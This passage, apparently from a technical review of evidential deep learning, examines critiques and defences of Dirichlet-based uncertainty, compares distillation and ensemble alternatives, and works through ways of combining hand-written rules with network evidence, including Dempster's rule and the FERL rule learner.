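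The 2018 loss is a partial exception. Its squared error still leads to a fixed target, but Shen and colleagues found no simple formula for it. They also simplified the KL penalty by applying it to all the evidence. The original penalty, which Hayta and colleagues write out, exempts evidence for the correct class. With that exemption, an image whose label is never in doubt has no finite target, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as evidence for the correct class grows. The main conclusion holds regardless of these details, because a loss averaged over everything the source could produce contains no sample size, so its minimum can't depend on one.

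### Flat uncertainty in trained networks

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues trained reverse-KL Prior Networks, Belief Matching and both versions of the Posterior Network on samples of increasing size. They measured uncertainty on held-out data by mutual information, which reflects how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads. Accuracy rose with sample size, but uncertainty stayed almost constant. The same happened on a two-dimensional toy problem, and Shen and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty spurious.

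They say the same of the aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data but changed with λ in their trained networks, as it does in the table. This fault is less serious, since the error becomes small when λ is small. A smaller λ also lowers the epistemic uncertainty, but by the same amount for a network trained on a thousand images as for one trained on a million, so it stays flat.

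A further experiment varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the networks detected four kinds of unfamiliar image. Smaller values gave a higher average AUROC. The formula suggests this is because they widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. With ten classes, the parameters for an image with no evidence sum to 10, while those for a familiar image should sum to 20 when λ = 0.1 and to 10,010 when λ = 0.0001. The training images were the same throughout, so raising the claimed number of observations per image from 10 to 10,000 improved detection but can't have made the reported evidence more accurate.

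### Evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. They point to the 2020 paper *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which starts from an ordinary softmax classifier and computes a quantity called the energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy reflects the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards. For a digit classifier with a score of 3 for "4" and 0 for every other digit, the energy is −3.4, and raising every score by 100 lowers it to −103.4. The 2020 method trains the classifier as usual and adds two penalties, one on familiar inputs whose energy is above a chosen limit and one on outliers whose energy is below a second limit.

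In a Prior Network each parameter is exp(zₖ), so the energy is exactly −log S. The network's targets correspond to energy limits of about −log ν for familiar inputs and −log K for outliers. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, these are −9.2 and −2.3. On this reading, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to write the rule that S should be large for familiar inputs and small for the rest.

If that is right, a cruder loss with the same aim should work about as well. Shen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters, a loss with no probabilistic justification. The networks detected both unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as before.

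The comparison is closest for methods that train on outliers. Belief Matching and the 2018 method have only the half of the loss that concerns familiar inputs. In the two-dimensional toy problem, Belief Matching couldn't tell the familiar region from the rest, whichever loss Shen and colleagues used, while Prior Networks and Posterior Networks could. But on real photos, neither training on outliers nor using density models gave a clear advantage. The energy interpretation therefore explains what the losses reward, but not why Belief Matching can detect unfamiliar photos.

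### Earlier proofs and an error in them

Shen and colleagues built on *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022), which set two requirements for a trustworthy Dirichlet output. Its uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and its distribution should shrink to a single list of probabilities when the data are unlimited. Bengs and colleagues claimed that the Posterior Network's loss fails these requirements for three ranges of λ. When λ is zero, the distribution collapses to a single list whatever the sample size. When λ is too large, it never collapses. When λ is positive but too small, they claimed, it again collapses too early.

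Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs of the last two claims. Both proofs took the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. (A uniform distribution of width w has differential entropy log w, which falls without limit as w approaches 0.) Because the loss subtracts λ times the entropy, a complete collapse would make the loss infinite for any positive λ, so training would never favour it. The correction shows that the claim about small λ is false. It also strengthens the claim about large λ, because the fixed target keeps some spread at every positive λ.

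So the published argument was partly wrong, but correcting it strengthens the case against these networks. Bengs and colleagues had left open the possibility that a careful choice of λ would work, and the theorem rules that out.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers asked whether any other loss could do better. For ordinary probabilities, the log loss is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues argued that there is practically no such rule for distributions over probabilities. Suppose someone draws a list of probabilities from the true distribution, then a label from that list, and scores the network's report on the label. The average score is

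Σ_y E[p_y] × score(report, y)

and it depends on the true distribution only through its average, E[p_y]. A fair coin and a coin that always lands the same way, with either side equally likely, give identical odds for one toss. No score based on one toss can reward a network for knowing which situation it is in.

Shen and colleagues accept the mathematics but consider it limited, because it covers only losses that score a network's output against labels. If a designer can construct the right distribution another way, they can train a network to match it directly.

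In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed what that distribution should be. If we drew many new training sets of the same size from the same source and trained an ordinary model on each, the spread of the models' predictions for one input would be the "reference distribution". It measures how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Jürgens and colleagues describe this choice as pragmatic and don't expect a final answer to what epistemic uncertainty is.

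The reference distribution narrows as the sample grows, as a very simple model shows. If the model just reports the share of one class among N labels, and the true share is 0.9, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.03 for N = 100 and 0.003 for N = 10,000. A Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and spread has parameters that sum to 99 and 9,999 respectively. The fixed target with λ = 0.01 has parameters that sum to 102, which is about right for the smaller sample and about a hundred times too low for the larger one. A designer could set λ to suit the sample size, but every familiar input would still get the same total, including inputs with few similar training examples.

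Jürgens and colleagues also studied losses that average the list of probabilities and then score the result, as the log loss from the 2018 paper does. That loss gives the parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) the same score because both give the first class an expected probability of 0.9. Without a further penalty, such losses leave the amount of evidence undetermined.

### Measuring disagreement between networks

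The reference distribution needs endless new data, so in practice people have to imitate it. Shen and colleagues trace the trouble with evidential networks to their reliance on a single trained model. Someone with only one model can't see how much its answers would have changed with different data, and the training needs an artificial target instead. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, works as follows:

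1. Draw 100 random subsets from the training set, each containing 80% of it.
2. Train an ordinary softmax network on each subset.
3. For every training image, collect the 100 lists of probabilities.
4. Train one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that gives those 100 lists a high density.

The last network needs only one pass per image when in use. The scoring-rule result doesn't apply to it, because it learns from 100 lists of probabilities for each image rather than a single label. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, its epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. They left for future work a full proof that this uncertainty eventually vanishes.

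The method requires 100 extra training runs. Using fewer than 100 networks made detection worse, especially when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. The method also assumes that the networks will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. But they all learn from overlapping samples of the same source, so they could all make the same confident mistake, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on four image collections: house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet and distorted copies of the familiar test images. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the four, with differential entropy as the score. Ensemble distillation is an older method with the same last two steps, but its 100 networks differ only in their random starting points and the randomness of training.

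| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 evidential network | 0.931 | 0.665 |
| Belief Matching | 0.941 | 0.679 |
| Prior Network (reverse KL) | 0.798 | 0.700 |
| Posterior Network | 0.927 | 0.704 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.630 | 0.546 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.936 | 0.809 |

Bootstrap distillation averaged 0.945 on CIFAR-10, hardly better than Belief Matching, which needs only one training run. The extra networks helped more when the familiar data was CIFAR-100, the harder collection. There, ensemble distillation was about 0.1 ahead of the best single-model method, and Shen and colleagues also report a clear advantage for bootstrap distillation. The 2018 network did no better than guessing on the distorted CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.499.

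Details of the set-up had large effects. The Natural Posterior Network's average on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.630 to 0.200 when the score was mutual information, so that measure usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the Prior Network detected TinyImageNet with an AUROC of only 0.631, even though it had trained on TinyImageNet as its outliers. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the conflict in the literature over Prior Networks to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the other images in the batch. Removing it improved the Prior Network's detection. Their default λ was 0.0001, far below the full weight of 1 in the 2018 schedule, which may be why the 2018 method did much better on house numbers here (0.965) than in Ray's comparison (0.843).

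Some researchers skip the distillation and calculate the Dirichlet distribution directly from the disagreement. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train 50 softmax networks from different random starting points. For each class, they take the mean μ and variance σ² of the 50 probabilities and solve for the total that a Dirichlet distribution with those values would have:

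S = μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1

They then average S over the classes. If the networks give a class an average probability of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03, S is 99. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 8. This method uses no evidential loss, so it avoids a failure that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki demonstrated on CIFAR-100. When they didn't phase in the KL penalty gradually enough, the evidential network's accuracy fell to 1%, the level of random guessing, while the sum of its Dirichlet parameters grew to about ten million. By the usual formula, its vacuity would be 0.00001, which indicates almost no uncertainty. Its calibration error was also lower than that of a successful run.

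A test of the method used 1,002 photos of skin conditions and let each system decline its most uncertain cases, with a threshold chosen to keep the error rate near 10%. The ensemble of 50 networks answered 701 cases with 89.9% accuracy. Two evidential networks answered 559 and 634 cases, with 91.4% and 91.3% accuracy. On all the photos, the ensemble was more accurate (80%, against 75% and 76%), as expected from averaging many networks, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the Dirichlet calculation. The test included no unfamiliar inputs.

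*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a single network. It runs the network 100 times on each input with dropout on, so that different units are missing each time, and uses the variation in the predicted class's probability. For a network trained on Titanic passenger records, the median uncertainty rose from 0.026 on passengers to 2.0 on records of forest fires. With the 2018 method, the median fell from 0.57 to 0.003, so that method was more certain about the unfamiliar data. One possible cause is that evidence grows with distance in ReLU networks. In the MNIST experiment, the dropout method's median rose from 0.33 for digits to 19 for clothing.

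Those values exceed 1, the maximum for vacuity. Hoblos and colleagues calculate K / S from an S that can be close to zero, whereas the 2018 method adds 1 to every parameter. Their score is therefore an unbounded measure of disagreement. They also report only medians, which don't show how often the score would confuse a familiar input with an unfamiliar one.

These methods address the complaint that evidential uncertainty comes from an artificial target, but some come closer than others to the reference distribution. Bootstrap distillation varies the data, as Jürgens and colleagues ask, though its subsets overlap heavily. An ensemble with different starting points varies only the training procedure, so its members could agree closely even after learning from a small, unrepresentative sample. Dropout varies neither, and its spread depends on the share of units the designer chooses to disable,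 much as the uncertainty depended on λ before.

### A Bayesian defence

In another response, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep the single network but dispute what its uncertainty is supposed to measure. They place the evidential losses within generalised Bayesian inference, in which an observation can count as more or less than one observation. If a label counts as τ observations, updating a flat prior with a label of class k gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 + τ for class k and 1 for every other class. Fitting a network to that distribution gives the loss Shen and colleagues analysed, with τ in place of ν. This gives λ a recognised role as the inverse of the weight given to each label.

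Liu and colleagues agree that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data, but deny that it should. They separate three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is about the label when the class probabilities are known, distributional uncertainty is about the class probabilities when the network's weights are known, and epistemic uncertainty is about the weights. An evidential network has one fixed set of weights, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty, and vacuity measures distributional uncertainty. They prove that when S is large, mutual information is close to (K − 1) / 2S, so it is proportional to vacuity if the prior weight is constant.

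This answers the charge that the losses are arbitrary and removes the contradiction between flat uncertainty and the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues class distributional uncertainty as a form of epistemic uncertainty, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. The practical objection remains, because someone who reads a vacuity of 0.02 as "the network has seen plenty of similar cases" is mistaken whatever the quantity is called.

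In the supporting experiments, across test images and several kinds of distortion, vacuity rose and fell with mutual information and with the variance of the class probabilities, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. The first three measures were expected to move together, because they all come from the same Dirichlet parameters and shrink as S grows. The ensemble's different pattern is more informative, and supports the view that vacuity doesn't measure uncertainty about the weights.

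Liu and colleagues also used their analysis to build a new version, GEDL. Its prior weight starts at the number of classes when there is no evidence and approaches a chosen constant as evidence grows. The weight on the KL penalty follows the total evidence accumulated during training instead of a fixed schedule, and the penalty covers all classes. The table gives AUPR for using vacuity to detect unfamiliar images. The figures for the other two methods come from their original papers or released networks.

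| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | 2018 method | R-EDL | GEDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 96.3% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 79.1% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.2% | 87.7% | 85.4% |

GEDL's better theory of the loss has not made it a reliably better detector. It beats the 2018 method in all four rows, but R-EDL in only two. Its results on CIFAR-10 varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of five to six percentage points.

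Hayta and colleagues argue more modestly that their simplified losses ease evidential training. The losses don't make the amount of evidence meaningful again, because losses of this kind don't distinguish (9, 1) from (90, 10). They also match the original losses least closely when evidence is low, and evidence should be low for unfamiliar inputs.

Their speech experiment shows what happens to vacuity when the loss doesn't control it. They withheld the most uncertain commands until accuracy on the rest reached 99.9%, then counted the share of all commands that the network had answered correctly. With vacuity as the measure of uncertainty, the share was 47% for an evidential network without the KL penalty, 62% for plain softmax, and about 80% for either one with the penalty. Softmax with entropy reached 88%. The figures vary considerably between runs, but they suggest that the KL penalty made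 vacuity useful, rather than the averaging over a Dirichlet distribution. All the commands were familiar, so the result doesn't conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that a smaller λ helps to detect unfamiliar images.

### A calibration test for the spread

The dispute would be easier to settle if people could check reported uncertainty against outcomes, as they do with ordinary probabilities. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes such a check for two-class problems. It calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs for which the model outputs the same distribution over probabilities, the actual frequency of the positive class equals that distribution's mean.

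A model might output the parameters (9, 1) for 100 inputs and (90, 10) for 200, both with a mean of 0.9. If the first class is correct for 80% of the first group and 95% of the second, it is correct for 90% overall, and an ordinary calibration test detects no error. Hoarau's test detects one because the mean is wrong within each group. This makes it stricter than the ordinary test, and Hoarau found that methods with about the same accuracy differed substantially on it.

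Hoarau also proved that if a model passes, the spread of its distribution gives no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. In the example, the spread was useful because the model failed. The wider distribution marked the group with more errors than the mean implied.

For the same reason, the test can't settle Shen and colleagues' objection. Hoarau shows that a network passes exactly when the average squared gap between its distribution's probabilities and the actual frequency equals the distribution's variance. That average is always the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so a network passes whenever its mean is right, however wide or narrow the distribution. A network that has reached the fixed target with a small λ would pass almost perfectly. For a true frequency of 0.9, its mean is 0.892 at λ = 0.01 and 0.899 at λ = 0.001, although the second network outputs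 ten times as much evidence. Failing the test is still a sign of trouble, but a network can pass even if its amount of evidence is meaningless. The test also doesn't cover inputs from outside the source of the labelled data.

### If only the ranking matters

The simplest defence of evidential uncertainty is that it can be useful even if its values have no meaning in themselves. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and choosing which examples to label next require only relative uncertainty. If unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones, the units don't matter. A designer can set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of familiar validation images, and reset it after retraining. Shen and colleagues also accept evidential networks as efficient tools for this purpose, as long as nobody relies on them to tell epistemic from aleatoric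 uncertainty.

That defence depends on the ranking being good, and the largest recent comparison is discouraging. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package of the same name and uses it to test many methods on ImageNet, all with a ResNet-50 network. When each method could decline its most uncertain images, an ordinary single network was hard to beat, and both the 2018 method and the Posterior Network consistently did worse. When epistemic uncertainty was used to detect texture images and nature photographs from iNaturalist, ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed the single network, but the two evidential methods were among the worst.

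Hofman and colleagues see this as support for the critics, though poor detection and meaningless units are separate faults. Evidential training is known to work poorly with many classes, and ImageNet has a thousand, so the training may have caused part of the failure. Either way, the results weaken the claim that evidential networks are a good heuristic at every scale. The claim still holds on CIFAR-10, since the 2018 method's average AUROC was within 0.02 of bootstrap distillation's in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

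A ranking is also not enough for combining the network's evidence with evidence from another source. Suppose another source adds 50 units of evidence for the less likely of the two classes, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If λ was 0.1, the parameters change from (10, 2) to (10, 52), and the expected probability of the first class drops from 0.83 to 0.16. If λ was 0.001, they change from (901, 101) to (901, 151), and the probability is still 0.86. Both networks could have learned from the same data and rank every input in the same order, yet the combined answers differ.

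## Treating a rule as a source of evidence

A written rule could supply the extra units in that calculation. Sensoy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that when a network detects a pattern in an image that supports a class, that class's Dirichlet parameter should increase. The network discovers these patterns during training, but a person could also write one by hand and decide how many units it is worth. Such a rule acts while the system is in use, whereas other methods use rules as penalties during training.

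### Adding units for a rule

In a hypothetical system, a network sorts road signs into four classes (stop, yield, speed limit and no entry). For one photo, it outputs 2, 9, 1 and 0 units of evidence, respectively. A separate detector counts the sign's sides. If it counts eight, the rule "eight sides means stop" adds 20 units to "stop".

| Situation | Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "yield" |
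| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | (3, 10, 2, 1) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Network and rule | (23, 10, 2, 1) | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Rule alone, no network evidence | (21, 1, 1, 1) | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Prohibition that deletes the evidence for "yield" | (3, 1, 2, 1) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The rule changes the answer from yield to stop. Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so the rule also lowers it, even though the rule and the network disagree.

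Now suppose the photo shows an octagonal wall clock. The network correctly outputs no evidence, but the detector counts eight sides and the rule fires. The system reports "stop" with a probability of 88% and a vacuity of 0.17, which is lower than the vacuity the network alone gave a real road sign. Whoever wrote the rule assumed the object would be a sign. A misfiring rule can therefore create confidence about an input that the network treated as unfamiliar.

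A prohibition is safer in this respect because it can't reduce the vacuity. "A sign with eight sides is not a yield sign" deletes the nine units for "yield", and the vacuity rises to 0.57. For the clock, there is no evidence to delete, so the vacuity stays at 1. A prohibition wrongly applied to a familiar sign can still remove correct evidence and make the wrong class the most probable. It doesn't rule the class out completely, though. "Yield" keeps a probability of 14% because the formula adds 1 to every class.

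The choice of 20 units is hard to justify. Even if engineers had looked at 20 eight-sided signs and found that all were stop signs, that count would not share a scale with the network's own units, which depend on its training settings.

### Changing the prior instead

A designer can also put the rule into the prior. Liu and colleagues write the Dirichlet parameters in a general form:

αₖ = eₖ + W aₖ, with vacuity u = W / S

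Here W is the prior weight, and the base rates aₖ, which sum to one, give the probability of each class before any evidence. In the standard network, W = K and the base rates are equal.

Suppose W stays at 4 and the rule changes the base rates to 0.7 for "stop" and 0.1 for each other class. The photo of the sign then has parameters of (4.8, 9.4, 1.4, 0.4). The probability of "stop" rises from 19% to 30%, "yield" still leads with 59%, and the vacuity is still 0.25. For the wall clock, the system gives "stop" a probability of 70%, but the vacuity is 1, so a person can see that the prediction comes only from the rule.

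The difference is partly in whether the rule's contribution is counted as evidence or as part of the prior. If we strengthen the prior by setting W to 24 and the base rate of "stop" to 21/24, the prior parameters are (21, 1, 1, 1), the same ones the rule produced by adding evidence. The Dirichlet distributions and the predictions are identical. But the vacuity is now 24/24 = 1 instead of 0.17 for the clock, and 24/36 = 0.67 instead of 0.11 for the sign. Any score that depends only on the distribution, such as its entropy, will be the same in both cases. A system that adds rules therefore needs to record the network's own evidence, whichever formula it uses.

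Liu and colleagues mention an existing method, MERIT, that sets the base rates to the class frequencies in the training data. In the road sign example, the base rates would instead change from image to image, depending on which rules fire.

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors (2024)* applies a prior at an earlier stage, to the network's weights. Designers write a loss that measures how badly a network violates their knowledge, then use unlabelled data to find a distribution over weights that favours networks with a low loss. They also choose a tolerance τ, which sets how strict the prior is. A violation of 2τ on one example multiplies a network's prior density by about 0.14. The knowledge affects what the network learns but doesn't add evidence to individual predictions.

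### Dempster's rule of combination

Adding units is simple, but it can't represent conflict between sources. Dempster's rule, which can, takes the masses that each source puts on sets of classes. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to the classes that both sets contain. Suppose the network puts 0.6 on "yield" and 0.4 on the full set of classes, while the hand-written rule puts 0.8 on "stop" and 0.2 on the full set.

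| | Rule: 0.8 on "stop" | Rule: 0.2 on the full set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network: 0.6 on "yield" | 0.48, no class in common | 0.12 on "yield" |
| Network: 0.4 on the full set | 0.32 on "stop" | 0.08 on the full set |

The 0.48 is the conflict, usually written κ. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − κ = 0.52, which gives 0.62 for "stop", 0.23 for "yield" and 0.15 for ignorance. This ignorance is lower than that of either source, even though the sources contradict each other.

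Lotfi Zadeh's objection concerns more extreme conflict. If one source gives 0.99 to "stop" and 0.01 to "no entry", and another gives 0.99 to "yield" and 0.01 to "no entry", the only overlap is "no entry". Dempster's rule then gives "no entry" a belief of 1, although each source gave it only 0.01. Ronald Yager's 1987 alternative moves the conflict to the full set. In the table's example, it would give 0.32 to "stop", 0.12 to "yield" and 0.56 to ignorance.

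*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* compares Dempster's rule and Yager's rule inside a network without symbolic rules. Three output layers, or heads, share one image encoder, and each produces its own mass function. Dividing by 1 − κ, as Dempster's rule does, also makes training less stable. In one calculation, the output changed up to 1.33 times as fast as the input at a conflict of 0.25 and up to about 5,000 times as fast at 0.9998, while for Yager's rule the maximum was always 1. The network using Dempster's rule therefore needed a numerical safeguard. With it, the network averaged an AUROC of 0.912 on seven unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.860 for Yager's rule and 0.895 for a standard evidential network. Yager's rule handles conflict more sensibly, but it didn't improve detection.

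Neither combination rule solves the wall clock problem. Combining any mass function with total ignorance leaves it unchanged, so if the network assigns all its mass to the full set, the result is the written rule's mass function, with 0.8 on "stop" and 0.2 on the full set.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If two sources each put 0.8 on "stop" and 0.2 on the full set, the combined ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and "stop" gets 0.96. This is reasonable for two detectors that examine different things. But suppose the two sources are the rules "eight sides means stop" and "eight sides and red means stop". Both rely on the same side counter, so one miscount can trigger both. A third such rule would raise the belief to 0.992. Adding units has the same fault, since each rule contributes its 20 units regardless of the others.

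One remedy is discounting, which multiplies a source's beliefs by a reliability between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to ignorance. With a reliability of 0.5, a belief of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the ignorance rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The network with three heads was supposed to learn these reliabilities from how much the heads disagreed. When one head received very noisy features, its learned reliability was still 0.99995. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* explains that heads on a shared encoder receive the same features, so their disagreement is too weak a signal. A written rule that uses a separate sensor would be a fairer test.

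### FERL: what a rule leaves unsaid becomes ignorance

A fixed number of units also does not reflect how well a rule fits the input. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a system that uses this fit, called FERL (Fast Evidential Rule Learning). FERL is a decision tree with fuzzy conditions, not a neural network, and it learns its rules from labelled data. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the temperature is low and the pressure is high".

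To place a condition, FERL finds the best cut-off in each of 25 random resamples of the training data. The median becomes the threshold θ, and the spread of the cut-offs determines the half-width h of a band around it. For a value x, the degree of truth of "low" is

(θ + h − x) / 2h, limited to the range from 0 to 1

With θ = 50 and h = 10, a value of 40 is fully low, 45 is 0.75 low and 60 isn't low at all. The opposite branch gets the remainder, so a value of 45 also follows it to a degree of 0.25. Multiplying the degrees along a path gives the rule's firing strength φ. The rule also stores p(c), the share of class c among the training examples it covers, and its mass function is

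m(c) = φ × p(c), m(full set) = 1 − φ

If a rule fires at 0.8 and its examples were 90% stop signs and 10% yield signs, it assigns 0.72 to "stop", 0.08 to "yield" and 0.2 to ignorance. A neighbouring rule that fires at 0.2, with examples that were 25% stop signs and 75% yield signs, assigns them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.70 for "stop", 0.12 for "yield" and 0.18 for ignorance.

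FERL outputs the set of classes whose plausibility (belief plus ignorance) is at least as high as the highest belief. In this example, "yield" has a plausibility of 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30, which is below 0.70, so the answer is just "stop". With 0.45 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.20 for ignorance, the answer would be "stop or yield". With 0.35 for "stop", 0.30 for "yield" and 0.35 for ignorance, every class would qualify, even the two with no belief, so FERL would abstain.

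This ignorance appears when an input lies inside a band and several leaves, which are the rules at the ends of the paths, each fire partially. Within the range of the training data, the leaves' firing strengths always sum to one. If one leaf fires fully, there is no ignorance, even if that leaf was based on only a few training examples. The ignorance is therefore not vacuity in the sense of missing data, though the amount of data has an indirect effect, because the bands should narrow as more data fix the cut-offs.

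FERL also measures double counting directly. The rules in a tree are nested; for example, "low temperature" is part of "low temperature and high pressure". Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined different sets of rules from the same trees and averaged the results over 30 datasets.

| What FERL combines | Average ignorance | Accuracy | Answer includes the right class | Average number of classes in the answer |
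| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rules, Dempster's rule | 0.07% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 1.00 |
| Leaves only, Dempster's rule | 22.9% | 83.2% | 92.3% | 1.70 |
| Leaves only, cautious rule | 37.2% | 69.6% | 96.8% | 3.05 |

When FERL combined all the rules, their nested evidence left almost no ignorance, and FERL almost never gave more than one class. Thierry Denœux's cautious combination rule, designed for dependent sources, keeps repeated support from accumulating, but it was too cautious here, giving an average of three classes per answer. FERL therefore uses only the leaves for large trees. For small trees, it still combines all the rules on a path, because the broader rules temper overconfident leaves.

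### Inputs outside the range, and new classes inside it

A tree has the same weakness as a ReLU network far from its training data. For example, a value of 5,000 fully satisfies the condition "above 50". FERL therefore records the range of training values at each condition and reduces the rule's firing strength outside that range, down to zero at a distance of one full range. If the training values ran from 20 to 60, the rule stops firing below −20 and above 100. When no rule fires, FERL assigns all the mass to ignorance and can identify the feature responsible.

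Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this limit on seven datasets with inputs outside the training range. The limit raised the AUROC for separating these inputs from familiar ones by their ignorance from 0.232 to 0.986, and accuracy on familiar data changed by 0.01 percentage points. The score of 0.232 means that FERL without the limit usually assigned less ignorance to the unfamiliar inputs than to the familiar ones. This fits the formulas, because inputs far outside the training range are far from any band and a single rule fires fully.

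The limit can't detect a new class whose features all lie within familiar ranges. To detect such a class, FERL examines the features that a rule doesn't test. It stores the average and variance of each of these features among the training examples the rule covers, then measures how many standard deviations a new input is from those averages. Suppose a rule for stop signs tests only colour and number of sides, and the training signs were about 75 cm wide with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A red octagonal sticker 10 cm wide satisfies the rule perfectly, but its width is 13 standard deviations from the average.

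Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this check by leaving one class out of training and using it as the unfamiliar input, on those of their 30 tabular datasets that have more than two classes. FERL's AUROC was 77.7%, compared with 77.4% for nearest-neighbour distance, 74.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 54.2% for the entropy of a softmax. FERL's lead of 0.3 points is negligible, since its score had a standard deviation of almost 11 points across datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, FERL rejected 36% of the unfamiliar ones and nearest-neighbour distance rejected 31%. FERL's results come entirely from the check on untested features. The ignorance mass was uninformative because the rules still fired on unfamiliar inputs.

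The accuracy test included the standard evidential network, which the detection test had left out. Across all 30 datasets, the network was 84.7% accurate. The largest version of FERL, which had an average of 143 rules, was 83.2% accurate, and a six-rule version was 77.8% accurate. Logistic regression reached 81.1% and an ordinary decision tree 79.8%. The evidential network was also better than FERL at ranking its answers so that a person could review the doubtful ones. FERL's main advantage over the network is that people can read its rules.

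Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also added random noise to every feature of familiar data. When the noise was as large as each feature's normal variation, accuracy fell to 50%. They had set a threshold on FERL's plausibilities so that its answers would include the right class 90% of the time on clean data. With the noise, the answers grew from 1.35 to 4.10 classes on average and included the right class 77% of the time. A method that used only the predicted probabilities still gave about one class and was right 55% of the time.

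### Rules over what a network sees

For images, FERL needs a concept detector, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained networks to estimate named attributes, such as colours and body parts, and then trained FERL on the estimates. They used CUB, which has photos of 200 bird species, and AwA2, which has photos of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. For the detection test, they trained both the detector and FERL without a fifth of the classes, and repeated this until every class had been left out once. They also chose the thresholds without these classes, so the test imitates unknown unknowns fairly well.

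| | FERL | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB, AUROC | 68.2% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| CUB, unseen species rejected | 10.2% | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| AwA2, AUROC | 86.2% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| AwA2, unseen animals rejected | 57.2% | 53.2% | 56.2% |

All three methods used the same estimated attributes and accepted more than 86% of the unseen birds on CUB. One reason may be that closely related species share most of their attributes. On AwA2, FERL rejected slightly more unseen animals at the chosen threshold, but its false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate was 76%, compared with 54% for the other two. FERL can also flag the attributes that look unusual, although these scores don't measure whether it flags the right ones.

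The quality of the detector limits how well every later step can work. On CUB, correcting the detector's probabilities to match the observed frequencies raised FERL's accuracy on familiar species from 59% to 65%. Logistic regression on the same attributes reached 71% because it uses many more of them for each decision.

### If people had written the rules

FERL accepts fuzzy terms from an expert, who could define what counts as "low". Replacing learned terms with sensible fixed ones may have little effect on accuracy. In tests of the smallest version, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez started with terms based on the quartiles of the data and then let training adjust them. The boundaries moved by an average of 1.3% of the feature's range, and the median change in accuracy was zero. But those starting terms came from data, and none of the tests used complete rules from an expert.

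A person who wrote "eight sides means stop" would also have to provide p(c), the share of eight-sided objects that are stop signs. The safeguards also need the normal range of each tested feature and the average and variance of every untested one. Without these, the rule would fire fully on the octagonal sticker and nothing would flag its width. FERL takes these numbers from training examples, but people are most likely to write rules where examples are scarce. An expert might know the usual width of a stop sign but probably wouldn't know the variances of 85 attributes.

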